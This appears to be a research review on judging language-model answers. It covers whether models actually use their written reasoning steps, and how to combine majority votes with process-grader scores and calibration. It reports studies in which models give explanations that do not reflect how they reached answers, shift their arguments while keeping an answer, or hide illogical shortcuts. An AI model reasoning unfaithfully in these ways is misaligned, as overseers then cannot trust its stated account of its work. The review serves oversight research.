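### Do harder problems make models use their steps?

Jia and Mu also tested whether difficulty matters. They used only questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) that the model had first answered correctly. The table shows how often an inserted error led to a wrong answer.

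| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The rise for Gemma could have come from the type of error, because the GSM8K errors were changed numbers and the others were false statements. Jia and Mu checked this by putting false statements into GSM8K chains, which led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time. Changed numbers in harder multi-step arithmetic led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time, so difficulty mattered much more than the type of error.

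The size of the effect is less certain. Two people who checked a random subset of Gemma's continuations attributed 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases to the inserted error, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The order of the three benchmarks stayed the same.

A model that ignored the error and solved the problem from scratch would also fail more often on harder problems. That might explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it, because the wrong continuations reused more of the inserted text than the ones that ignored the error.

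DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, which learned from a reasoning model, doesn't fit the pattern well. It resisted most inserted errors even though it was the least accurate of the three models on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu suggest that its training taught it to check its work.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested the same idea without changing the text. Their models answered questions by following chains of two to six facts about invented names. The researchers replaced a model's internal activity at one step with activity from a run in which that step had a different result. If the model used the step, its final answer should change to the one that followed from the new result.

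It did so in 76.9% of cases for Qwen3-4B, and the rate hardly changed with the number of facts. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68% with two facts to 30% with six, so a harder problem doesn't guarantee that a weak model will use its steps. But these were lookup tasks, and fewer than half of the smaller model's runs were both correct and in the required format, so the result may not carry over to mathematics.

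### Errors corrected without comment

A model can also write a wrong step, silently use the correct value later, and reach the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o, in a problem about a man who has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left. GPT-4o wrote the incorrect equation y = 2 × y, then used y = 2 × 70 = 140 without mentioning the change. A strict grader would be right to reject the equation, but the later steps didn't rely on it.

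Barez and colleagues cite this work when they call such errors frequent in multi-step mathematics. But Arcuschin and colleagues found them in only 0% to 2.1% of right answers from five models, which they treat as a negative result. They suspect that the models had seen the benchmark questions in training and remembered the answers. On the MATH problems, the rate was at most about 2%, far below the 18.8% of right answers in which ProcessBench found flawed reasoning. The two studies used different models and methods, but silent correction seems unlikely to explain most of those flaws.

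### What a flaw says about the answer

A flaw in a model's written steps can be evidence that its answer is wrong, even if the model didn't use those steps. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B still reached the right answer after about 96% of inserted errors. But in ProcessBench, when models made their own mistakes on GSM8K problems, only 3.4% of the flawed solutions had the right answer.

These figures come from different models and, more importantly, measure different things. Jia and Mu inserted errors into questions that the model could already solve, so the errors weren't evidence about its ability. But a model's own mistake may be a sign that it doesn't understand the problem, so the mistake can be evidence against the answer even if it didn't cause the answer.

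An overseer can reasonably give a flaw less weight when the model seems to have reached its answer another way and explained it badly. A flaw in a step the model did use deserves more weight, because it may have caused the answer as well as revealing a lack of understanding. This is an inference, since none of these experiments measured how strongly a model's own mistakes predict wrong answers once it is known whether the model used the steps.

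Unfaithfulness alone is poor evidence that A is wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compared the earlier steps a model relied on with those that logically supported each new step. A greater mismatch at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty, but only weakly or inconsistently with wrong answers.

### What repeated answers are worth

Arcuschin and colleagues also found that a model can repeat one answer while changing its arguments. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 times whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "no" 198 times, and in the example they show, it reasoned from the hemisphere each place is in. When they reversed the question, the right answer became "yes", but the model still said "no" 126 times. In the example of this, it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places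 on different continents.

They tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs of questions. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy differed by at least half between the two versions and the errors matched a wider preference for "yes" or "no". The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. A fixed preference isn't the only explanation, because the order of the question might change which facts a model recalls.

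If the model already had its answer before writing each of the six A chains, they should count for little more than one guess. That guess may still be good. Gemma 2 9B answered 89.8% of the social questions correctly without any reasoning in Cox and colleagues' tests. If the answer comes from the steps, six separate derivations should add more, because a mistake in one needn't affect the others. This is also an inference, because no experiment here compared votes from the two kinds of chain.

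Even steps that the answer depends on may not give independent support, since samples on the same question tend to share errors. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for illogical shortcuts in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. When they sampled new solutions to problems with confirmed shortcuts, 65% contained a shortcut, against a baseline of 18.8%.

### Does unfaithfulness make step grading worthless?

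Grading the written steps may be wasted effort if the model didn't use them, but hard problems might force it to use them. The results for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA and for Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard support this, though the results for GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-1.7B show that it isn't a general rule.

Difficulty also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that, on the same MMLU questions, the answers of larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family could be predicted earlier in their reasoning. Many problems that older models had to reason through may therefore be easy for a 2026 model, and its written steps on those problems may contribute less to its answers.

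A better reply doesn't depend on difficulty. Unfaithfulness weakens the case against an answer with flawed steps, but it doesn't weaken a proof the overseer has checked, because a valid proof holds no matter how the model found it.

Wrong answers also tend to come with errors in the steps, even when the steps didn't produce them. In 195 of 200 sampled chains where Cox and colleagues had pushed the model into a wrong answer, a language-model judge found a false premise or a conclusion that didn't follow. But the judge knew the right answer, and some of the pushes were strong enough to make the writing incoherent. A grader without the right answer would probably catch fewer of the errors a model makes when it hasn't been pushed.

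Arcuschin and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that chains are more useful for rejecting answers than for certifying them, because a chain may omit what influenced the model. That is a good reason not to certify a chain as an account of how the model decided, but it matters less for a mathematical proof, where a grader can check everything the conclusion needs. For factual questions, the grader must also know the facts. The models in their study sometimes gave different release dates for the same film depending on the order of the question, and a grader that checked only the logic could pass both versions.

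If a model doesn't use its written steps, rewarding good steps in training could improve its explanations without changing how it finds answers. This is also an inference. Researchers can, however, train models to base their answers on their steps. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models to rely more on the steps that logically support each conclusion, which improved faithfulness on their measures without reducing accuracy.

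### Testing a particular disagreement

An overseer with answers A and B could run some of these tests directly on the chains. They would need to compare continuations from each edited chain with continuations from the unedited text, because answers also vary by chance.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an answer before the doubtful step | A appears as often as before | A doesn't need that step |
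| Insert an error into a sound step | The answer changes to fit the error | The model uses that step |
| Replace a doubtful step in an A chain with the matching step from a B chain | The answer changes to B | The disagreement may depend on that step |
| Reverse a comparison question | The model gives the same "yes" or "no" | A preference for that word may explain the votes |

The replacement test is an extension of these experiments, and none of them tried it on a conflict between a vote and a grader.

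A model that answers A without writing any steps may also be able to derive A properly, so the quick answer doesn't prove that the chains leading to A are unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that when the model's initial belief was strong, its answers mostly stayed the same with and without reasoning, and that unfaithful chains were more common when the belief was weak.

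When a model gives a different answer after reasoning than it gives immediately, the later answer deserves more trust if reasoning improves that model's accuracy on similar questions with known answers. In Cox and colleagues' tests, reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction from 65.4% to 89.6%, but lowered Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy on anachronisms from 77.6% to 67.2%.

Editing the text can also exaggerate how much a model normally uses its steps. For Qwen3-4B, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that text edits changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases, compared with 76.9% for changes to the model's internal activity. The gap was largest on the easiest questions. One possible reason for the gap is that the model can detect an edit in its own text and adjust to it. The internal test avoids this problem but requires access to the model's activity, which an overseer using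 a commercial model through an ordinary interface doesn't have.

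## How should votes and step scores be combined?

In the eight-chain example, the raw scores summed to 1.80 for A and 1.75 for B. Summing counts each low-scoring chain for A as slight support for A. Whether it is support depends on how often right and wrong chains get such low scores.

### What each chain adds to its answer

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, worked out how much each chain should count. They assume that exactly one of m candidate answers is right and that, beforehand, each is equally likely to be the right one. They also assume that the model reaches the right answer with probability q and spreads its mistakes evenly, so each wrong answer has probability (1 − q)/(m − 1).

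The derivation assumes that the chains are independent given the right answer, and that each chain's score depends on that chain and the right answer but not on the other chains. These assumptions let the overseer multiply probabilities across chains, or equivalently add their logarithms.

Kuang and colleagues also assume that a chain's chance of getting a given score depends only on whether its answer is right. Let f₁(s) be how often chains with right answers get a score of s, and f₀(s) how often chains with wrong answers do.

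Suppose A is right. Each chain that ends in A adds log q + log f₁(s) to the log-probability of everything the overseer has seen. Each of the other chains is wrong, so it adds log[(1 − q)/(m − 1)] + log f₀(s).

To compare A with B, it helps to start from a baseline in which every chain is wrong. The baseline is the same whichever answer is under test, so it can't change the ranking and drops out. What remains is a correction for the chains that end in the answer under test. For each of them, the correction is the difference between the two contributions above:

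weight = log[f₁(s)/f₀(s)] + log[q(m − 1)/(1 − q)]

The first part of a chain's weight, the score term, is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often right chains get this score as wrong ones do. The second part, the vote term, is the chain's weight before its reasoning is judged. An answer's total is the sum of its chains' weights, and the answer with the highest total is the most probable. With natural logarithms, a lead of d over another answer means odds of e^d to 1.

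If the grader's scores carry no information, the score term is zero and every chain has the same weight. The rule then reduces to a majority vote, as long as q is above 1/m. *Beyond Majority Voting*, a 2025 paper on combining models, proves the matching result that a plain majority is the best rule when all voters are equally accurate.

The vote term depends on m as well as q. Kuang and colleagues set m to the number of different answers among the samples, so one chain with an answer no other chain gives can change every weight. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), which derives the same kind of weight for votes by different models, notes this dependence on the observed answers. A larger m makes each vote count for more, because six wrong chains would be less likely to agree if there were more possible answers. That reasoning fails when one wrong answer is especially likely, and Althoubi's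 collision index suggests that this is common.

### When a low score counts against an answer

Suppose a grader scores each chain either low or high, and gives low scores to 20% of right chains and 60% of wrong ones. Let q be 0.7 and m be 2. Out of 100 chains, 70 are right and 30 are wrong, so 14 right chains and 18 wrong ones score low.

A low-scoring chain is therefore more likely to be wrong than right. With only two candidates, if a chain for A is wrong, B must be right. The chain's weight is log(14/18), or −0.25, so a seventh low-scoring chain for A would make A less likely, whereas it would help A in a majority vote or a raw-score vote.

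With three candidates, the 18 wrong chains would split into nine for each wrong answer. The 14 right chains would outnumber either group, so the weight would be positive, at log(14/9), or +0.44. In general, with m candidates, a chain counts against its answer when its chance of being right, given its score, is below 1/m.

A low score is also weaker evidence against an answer when right answers often come with flawed reasoning. With q at 0.7, two candidates and a perfect grader, a low-scoring chain would have a weight of +0.19 at the ProcessBench flaw rate for Omni-MATH, which still slightly favours its answer. At the rate for GSM8K, the weight would be −2.5, which counts against the answer.

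Kuang and colleagues found negative weights for low scores when they fitted the formula to real models and graders. They also tried a much simpler weight, s − b, and searched from −1 to 1 for the cut-off b that gave the best accuracy. The best cut-off was above zero for every model. They report the same for a second version that uses log-odds, but every cut-off between 0 and 1 makes some weights negative in that version, so the search couldn't have given a different result.

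In the eight-chain example, even a small cut-off b would change the result of the raw-score vote. Subtracting b from each score lowers A's total by 6b but B's by only 2b, so B wins for any b above 0.0125.

### The eight chains under different assumptions

In the example, with the same q of 0.7 and two candidates, each chain's vote adds log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. For the grader above, a low score adds log(0.2/0.6), or −1.10, and a high score adds log(0.8/0.4), or 0.69. A's six low-scoring chains total −1.51 and B's two high-scoring chains total 3.08, so B wins.

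A weaker grader reverses the result. If it gives low scores to 45% of right chains and 55% of wrong ones, a low score subtracts only 0.20 and a high score adds 0.20, so answer A wins 3.88 to 2.10.

Both results assume independence. If the six low scores for A are one judgement repeated, the overseer should count the score term once per answer. With the better grader, A then gets 6 × 0.85 − 1.10, or 3.99, and B gets 2 × 0.85 + 0.69, or 2.39, so A wins again.

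The chains behind each answer may be reworded copies of one derivation. The overseer has then seen only one chain for A and one for B, and should count each chain's vote and step scores once. The vote terms cancel, and B wins by 1.54 to −0.25.

| Assumptions | A's total | B's total | Winner | Chance that the winner is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better grader, all independent | −1.51 | 3.08 | B | 99% |
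| Weaker grader, all independent | 3.88 | 2.10 | A | 86% |
| Better grader, one judgement per answer | 3.99 | 2.39 | A | 83% |
| Better grader, one derivation per answer | −0.25 | 1.54 | B | 86% |

These figures are illustrative. No one measured the error rates, and real chains would fall somewhere between full independence and exact copies. Even so, the same eight chains and the same grader can support either answer, depending on how much the evidence overlaps.

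The overlap also determines how accurate a grader must be to overturn a 6–2 vote. If the grader makes both kinds of mistake equally often, B wins with an error rate of up to almost 40% when all eight scores are independent, but the rate must be below about 16% when the scores amount to one judgement per answer.

Reading the chains may help determine how much to discount the votes, since the effective sample size can't settle this. If the grader objects to the same step in all six A chains, for example, its objections are probably either all correct or all mistaken.

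Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumptions simplify how responses depend on one another. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) adds up log-odds from repeated checks by a verifier. It calls the sum a heuristic, partly because the checks may depend on each other and partly because the ratio a verifier reports is only its own estimate, which may differ from how often right and wrong answers receive that verdict.

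### How the rules compare on average

Kuang and colleagues tested their method on 35 pairs of models and graders. The five models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and each wrote 32 solutions per problem on MATH and 112 on MATH-500. The table shows averages over the 25 pairs for which they give detailed results.

| Rule | MATH, 32 samples | MATH-500, 112 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.5% | 53.3% |
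| Best-of-N | 59.4% | 52.2% |
| Raw-score weighted vote | 60.2% | 55.3% |
| Calibrated vote, s − b | 61.9% | 55.9% |
| Calibrated vote, log-odds of s minus log-odds of b | 62.2% | 56.0% |
| Full formula with estimated curves | 60.2% | 54.7% |
| Full formula with the answer key | 65.4% | 61.5% |

Best-of-N beat the majority vote on one set and lost to it on the other. Both weighted votes beat best-of-N and the majority vote. Calibration added another 2.0 points on MATH but only 0.8 on MATH-500. Across all 35 pairs, the log-odds vote matched the raw-score vote's accuracy with 37.1% of the samples on MATH and 21.3% on MATH-500.

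On MATH, two of the five models had a majority-vote accuracy 5.2 points higher in the results for Skywork-PRM-1.5B than in those for the other four graders. A majority vote ignores the grader, so the accuracy should be the same in all of them. The differing results must come from different samples or problems, even though Kuang and colleagues say that all the methods used identical responses. Comparisons between rules for the same grader should still be fair.

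The choice of grader mattered much more for best-of-N than for the calibrated vote. On MATH-500, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the grader, best-of-N scored 59.1%, almost as high as the calibrated vote's 59.7%. With a grader trained on human labels, best-of-N scored only 48.3%, five points below the majority vote, while the calibrated vote scored 54.0%, slightly above it.

Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that a majority vote could beat a trained grader. They drew eight samples per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks. On average, the majority vote was right on 66.2% of problems, while best-of-8 with their first three graders was right on 64.4% to 65.5%. At least one of the eight samples was right on 74.7% of problems, so both methods missed many available right answers.

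Those graders roughly tied with the vote on the easier sets and fell behind mainly on two others. On Minerva Math, for example, the majority vote scored 41.2% and the graders scored 37.1% to 40.1%. Zhang and colleagues' final graders did better than the vote, scoring 67.6% with 7 billion parameters and 69.3% with 72 billion. The smaller one beat the vote on all seven benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues add that a grader can do worse on such a test because it judges the reasoning correctly. If it gives a low score to a chain that reaches the right answer through bad steps, best-of-N may return a wrong answer instead. A vote that includes every chain reduces this risk because one low score does not remove a chain from consideration.

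A verifier has an advantage over a majority vote when the samples tie. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) tested a small verifier on MATH-500 with two samples per problem. The majority vote scored 70.0%, slightly below the 71.0% from a single answer generated without random sampling, because two samples that disagree have no majority. Weighting the votes by the verifier's scores gave 72.7%.

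Differences of a point or two in accuracy matter more than they seem to, because on most problems the samples are either all right or all wrong, so every rule gets the same result. In their paper on hybrid votes, *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) drew 128 samples for each of 500 competition problems. Every sample was right on more than half of the problems, and none was right on about 100. The rules could therefore differ in accuracy on fewer than 150 problems, so an average over all 500 is a poor measure of how well a rule handles those.

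### Hybrid votes

Han and colleagues also proposed two simpler ways to combine the signals, neither of which needs labelled examples to choose its weights. The first returns the most common answer if it has at least half of the votes. Otherwise, it returns the answer of the chain whose lowest step score is highest.

The second computes each answer's share of the votes and the average score of its chains. It rescales both measures so that the highest value becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0, then averages the two for each answer.

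In tests by Han and colleagues with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and three graders, both rules generally beat the majority vote and best-of-N. The gains were largest where the grader alone did worse than the vote. The second rule was usually more reliable, and it recovered more right answers when 20 to 40 of the 128 samples were right. Han and colleagues warn that neither rule may help when the majority vote is much less accurate than the grader.

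Neither rule helps much in the eight-chain example, though. The first returns A because A has 75% of the votes, and would return A no matter how badly its chains scored.

The second gives an exact tie. With only two answers, rescaling gives A a 1 for votes and a 0 for scores, and gives B the opposite. The same would happen with a 7–1 split, or if B's average score were barely above A's.

A ninth chain with a third answer would break the tie, but the winner would depend on that chain's score, which shouldn't matter. If the chain scored 0.10, A would win by 0.63 to 0.60. If it scored 0.20, B would win by 0.60 to 0.57. The third answer loses either way, but its score determines how far apart A and B are after rescaling. A third answer also affects the formula of Kuang and colleagues, through m, but the ninth chain's score doesn't change how A and B compare under that formula.

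A program can also learn the combination from examples. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small ranking model on five features of each answer, such as its share of the votes relative to the leading answer and how far any step strays from the topic of its chain. With 99 samples from Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking model was more accurate than the majority vote by 3.6% on MATH-500 and by 8.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. These gains are relative, so an accuracy of 50% would rise to 51.8% or 54%, respectively.

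The ranking model has no process grader, and its features measure similarity instead of validity. One feature counts how often chains with the same answer have similar intermediate steps, which Marina and colleagues take as a sign of stable reasoning. Six copies of one mistaken derivation would also score high on that feature, so an overseer can't use such a ranker to check whether the doubts about A's steps are justified.

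### What calibration needs

Rewriting the formula shows why calibration matters. A chain's weight equals the log-odds that it is right, given its score, plus log(m − 1), where m is the number of candidate answers. With two candidates, log(m − 1) is zero, so if chains scoring 0.30 were right 30% of the time, each would have a weight of log(0.30/0.70), or −0.85.

Taking all eight scores in the example at face value gives A −5.11 and B 3.93, or odds of more than 8,000 to 1 for B. Eight samples and one grader are too little evidence for odds that high, which depend on full independence and on the scores being exactly right at face value.

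The overseer can check the second condition with past questions whose answers are known. The labels should record whether each chain's answer was right, because the formula concerns answers. A grader can be perfectly calibrated on whether steps are valid and still need correction to predict whether answers are right. For the same reason, a high total for an answer doesn't show that any of the chains behind it is valid.

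Kuang and colleagues calibrated the vote with 1,000 labelled questions for MATH and 100 for MATH-500. They calculate that using the smaller set saves computation overall after 127 queries, because the calibrated vote needs far fewer samples. But that estimate leaves out the work of labelling the questions with correct answers, which may be the hardest part outside mathematics.

A hundred calibration questions can also be too few. With the DeepSeek 7B model and Skywork-PRM-1.5B on MATH-500, the log-odds vote averaged 58.6% over three random calibration sets, with a spread of 3.5 points, while the raw-score vote scored 60.3% without calibration. In a separate test on MATH, larger calibration sets improved the results.

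The number of labels needed depends on what the correction has to learn, and more labels don't help if the correction has the wrong mathematical form. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted their grader with two numbers, one that stretches the log-odds of its scores and one that shifts them, and report that about 100 labels were enough for its best quality. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, found that a more flexible correction sharply reduced errors in the predicted probabilities once it had about 30 labels, while the two-number correction barely reduced them.

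### Why the full formula did worse than a simple cut-off

The simple calibrated votes beat the full formula in the tests, which is surprising because the formula is supposed to be the best possible rule. But the formula needs the true values of f₁, f₀ and q for the question at hand, and an overseer has only estimates.

Kuang and colleagues estimated the score curves from all the calibration questions together, but the best curve varied greatly between questions. They estimated q by averaging the calibrated scores of the new question's chains. For most graders, this estimate was off by more than 0.2 on average.

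An error of that size can easily change the winner. In the eight-chain example, lowering q from 0.7 to 0.5 reduces the vote term from 0.85 to zero. Because A has four more votes than B, this shifts the odds towards B by a factor of about 30. With the weaker grader, A's lead of roughly 6 to 1 would become a 5 to 1 lead for B.

Estimating q from the scores also counts low scores twice. They reduce A's score terms directly, and they lower the estimate of q, which reduces the weight of every vote. If the grader is wrong about the A chains, the error affects both the score terms and the vote weight.

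To find out how much the estimates mattered, Kuang and colleagues replaced them with the true values for each question. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on MATH, the full formula scored 58.5% with the estimates in this test. The true q raised that to 62.4%, the true score curves raised it to 62.6%, and both together raised it to 65.8%.

They also simulated a grader whose scores followed the same two curves on every question. With that grader, the full formula averaged 57.1%, ahead of 55.8% for the log-odds vote, 54.9% for the raw-score vote and 53.3% for the majority. The formula works when its assumptions hold, but real graders are harsher on some questions than on others. Kuang and colleagues tried to train a model to predict the right curve for each question but failed.

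### New kinds of question

A correction learned on one set of questions may not suit another. Kuang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and a grader called VersaPRM on 11 subjects, including law, chemistry and history. When the calibration questions came from the same subject as the test, the log-odds vote averaged 58.8%, the raw-score vote 57.7% and the majority vote 54.6%.

When the calibration data came from a different subject, the log-odds vote averaged 58.2% and the raw-score vote 57.6%, so about half of calibration's small advantage remained. The full formula scored 57.0%, below the raw-score vote, although Kuang and colleagues say their methods consistently beat the alternatives in this test.

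A change in difficulty can be worse than a change in subject. Park and colleagues tried three standard corrections that adjust every score by the same rule. These could help when the grader scored nearly everything too high, as it did for the weakest models. They typically failed on the AIME competition problems, which were harder than the problems used for calibration. A single rule can't correct a grader whose scores are about right on easy problems and far too high on hard ones.

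In a weighted vote, an overconfident grader favours the popular answer because more chains add their inflated scores to it. Agnihotri and Kapoor's grader is overconfident on hard problems, where the majority is least reliable. Its score of 0.28 against a true 0.17 is an excess of about 0.64 per chain in log-odds. If every chain in the eight-chain example had the same excess, A would gain 0.64 six times and B only twice, which would multiply the odds in A's favour by 13.

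Recalibration can correct the size of a grader's scores, but it can't add knowledge the grader lacks. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) reports that a newer calibration method brought large improvements for graders that already ranked solutions reliably. A grader may not rank solutions reliably outside its own field. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that graders trained on mathematics missed most errors in medical reasoning.

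If such a grader gives right and wrong chains the same scores, the score term should be zero, which leaves the overseer with only the vote. Before using the grader on a new kind of question, the overseer should therefore compare its scores for right and wrong chains on a few dozen examples with known answers. If the two sets of scores look alike, calibrating them won't help.

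## What happens when the majority answer is overruled?

When the overseer follows the process grader and returns B instead of A, the override is a rescue if A is wrong and B is right, and a regression if A is right. If both answers are wrong, accuracy doesn't change.

Average accuracy doesn't show how many overrides were of each kind. If a method makes R rescues and D regressions on N questions, then

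change in accuracy = (R − D) / N

In Kuang and colleagues' tests on MATH, best-of-N beat the majority vote by 1.9 points. This net gain doesn't show how often the grader overruled a correct majority answer. For every 1,000 questions, the grader could have corrected 19 wrong answers and replaced no right ones, or corrected 119 and replaced 100. An overseer could follow the grader with confidence in the first case, but in the second it would be right only slightly more than half the time when the choice affected whether the answer was correct. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* has the same limitation, since it compares its grader with a vote of eight by average accuracy on each dataset.

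### New chains, programs and other models

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, counted rescues and regressions separately. They gave 150 questions, 30 from each of five recent mathematics contests, to three open reasoning models: an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model (R1-8B), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. Each model's majority answer came from 16 chains. They replaced it only if at least k of eight further attempts agreed on a different answer, and they tried every k from five to eight.

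The majority answer was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 chains reached the right answer 87.7% of the time. So when the majority was wrong, the right answer was present in only 43% of cases (margin of error 32% to 56%). In the other 57%, even a perfect process grader would have had no right answer to choose.

New attempts can produce answers that the original chains missed, but more chains from the same model rarely did. They overrode the vote in 1.0% of cases with k at five, and in none with k at seven or eight. When the original answer was wrong, the eight new chains failed to agree in 60% of cases and confirmed the wrong answer in 31%.

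Results were better when the model wrote eight Python programs to compute the answer and Ma and Zhang ran them. The table gives the results per 100 cases.

| Programs that had to agree | Overrides | Rescues | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 6 of 8 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 7 of 8 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 of 8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0 |

Requiring five programs or six gave similar gains in accuracy, but only the five-program rule changed right answers to wrong ones. The absence of such errors under the stricter rules doesn't prove that those rules are safe, because the unanimous overrides came from only eight different questions. Even if 30% of such overrides changed a right answer to a wrong one, there would be about a 6% chance (0.7⁸) of seeing none in eight.

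Running the code seems to matter. In a separate test with gpt-oss-20b, Ma and Zhang either ran the programs or asked the model to predict their output. Running them produced 15 overrides and raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions produced no overrides at the same threshold. But the 15 overrides came from only five questions, and a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. In 29% of the cases where the vote was wrong, fewer than five of the eight programs produced a usable answer.

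### Is the weaker model's vote worth keeping?

Another model can also supply the eight new attempts. When Qwen3-30B supplied them for R1-8B with k at five, accuracy rose by 14.0 points, far more than with programs. But Qwen3-30B was a much better model, and its own vote of 16 was 84.2% accurate, compared with 69.6% for R1-8B's. The combination was 0.7 points less accurate than Qwen3-30B's vote of 16, and 0.4 points less accurate than a vote among the same eight Qwen3-30B chains.

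None of the six pairings clearly beat the stronger model working alone. When k was five or six, using the weaker model as the helper caused more regressions than rescues.

Requiring more chains to agree made these overrides rarer but not always more reliable. With the more accurate helpers, 84% of overrides were rescues when seven chains had to agree and 54% when all eight had to, though the unanimous overrides came from only five questions.

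If the grader is a strong general model, the overseer should consider asking it the question directly. If the grader's own answers are more accurate than the majority vote, its grading of the weaker model's steps may add little.

### Judges that choose among answers

In an appendix, Ma and Zhang describe earlier tests with verifiers and judges. The verifiers and judges were used only when agreement was below 80%, so they never overruled the largest majorities.

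In one test, the base model judged each of the five leading answers four times. It overrode the majority answer in 12 sets of chains, six of them based on a single favourable verdict. A stricter version, which required every verdict to reject the majority answer and accept the same alternative, raised accuracy by only 0.1 points.

A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did better when it chose among R1-8B's leading answers. It raised accuracy by 4.9 points on the test questions but lowered it by 1.1 points on the development questions. It was given only the problem and a list of answers, so it could not grade the reasoning steps.

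In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) had a model read the reasoning steps, and it usually did worse than the majority vote. Qwen3-4B wrote 24 chains of reasoning for each GSM8K question and then reviewed its own work. On 242 disputed questions, the majority vote was right 78.1% of the time. When the model read chains for the competing answers and chose between them, it was right 43% to 62% of the time, depending on the set-up.

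Asking the model to solve the problem again after reading the chains helped, but the best result was 70.9%, compared with 77.0% for the majority vote on a similar set. In another test, the model compared summaries of the reasoning behind each answer. When an alternative answer needed no minimum level of support, the model overrode the majority 42 times, correcting 7 wrong answers and replacing 29 correct answers with wrong ones.

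Showing the model the competing answers without the reasoning raised accuracy from 64.7% to 70.6% on 119 harder questions. The model may have found its own faulty arguments persuasive when it reread them. However, these tests used different sets of questions, and a small model reviewing its own reasoning is a poor substitute for a trained process grader.

### Overturning 18 votes to 4

After these failures, Cai and colleagues built a more cautious rule, which keeps the majority answer unless new evidence outweighs the votes. It compares the two leading answers with the score

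Δ = log[(b₂ + 1)/(b₁ + 1)] + r_f log[(f₂ + 1)/(f₁ + 1)] + r_g log[(g₂ + 1)/(g₁ + 1)]

and switches to the challenger if Δ is positive. The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the majority answer and its challenger, and b counts the original votes. For f, the model solves the question 24 more times, each time first stating what the question asks. For g, it solves the question about four more times, starting from one of the competing interpretations. Each r is the share of those new attempts that end in either of the two answers.

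In one example, 18 of the 25 original chains agreed on a wrong answer, 4 gave the right one, and the other 3 each gave a different answer. The majority's 72% agreement was close to the 75% in the eight-chain example. The new solutions favoured the challenger by 13 to 8, and the guided ones favoured it by 4 to 0. The three terms are about −1.34, 0.39 and 1.61, which add up to 0.66, so the rule switched to the right answer.

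Four guided solutions outweighed a lead of 14 votes because the formula treats each source as a single opinion, however many attempts it contains. This keeps many similar chains from dominating, but it also gives a few attempts much influence. All the evidence comes from the same model, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the sources may share mistakes.

Across three models and three mathematics benchmarks, the rule overruled the majority 168 times. It corrected a wrong answer 78 times, replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 35 times, and replaced one wrong answer with another 55 times. The net gain was 43 correct answers out of 6,267, or 0.7 percentage points. These totals mix narrow majorities with wide ones, so they don't show how often the rule was right when it overruled a majority as large as A's.

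### When can one vote change the result?

A simpler way to use a grader is to let its verdict replace one vote. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, proves that when an odd number of judges vote "correct" or "incorrect", replacing one vote can change the result only if the margin is one vote. A replacement can turn a 4–3 vote into 3–4, but it can't overturn a 5–2 vote, no matter how accurate the grader is. It can't overturn the vote in the eight-chain example either, because A would still lead 5 to 3.

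Shu had seven language models vote on whether each of 3,241 computer programs was correct, then replaced one randomly chosen vote with the result of running about a fifth of the program's tests. Accuracy rose by 11.2 points on the 16.2% of programs with a 4–3 vote and didn't change on the others, so the overall gain was 1.8 points. Replacing one vote can't overturn a larger majority, so 370 of the panel's 569 errors couldn't be corrected this way.

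One program used a formula to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. The formula was right, but four of the seven judges rejected it, including one that gave its own mistaken derivation. The program passed the tests, which reversed the verdict. A process grader that only reads the steps could make the same mistake as those four judges.

Unlike most graders, a partial run of the tests could never reject a correct program, because a correct program was defined as one that passed the full set. A partial run could still miss a bug. Used alone, it was right 87.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the best rule that kept the panel.

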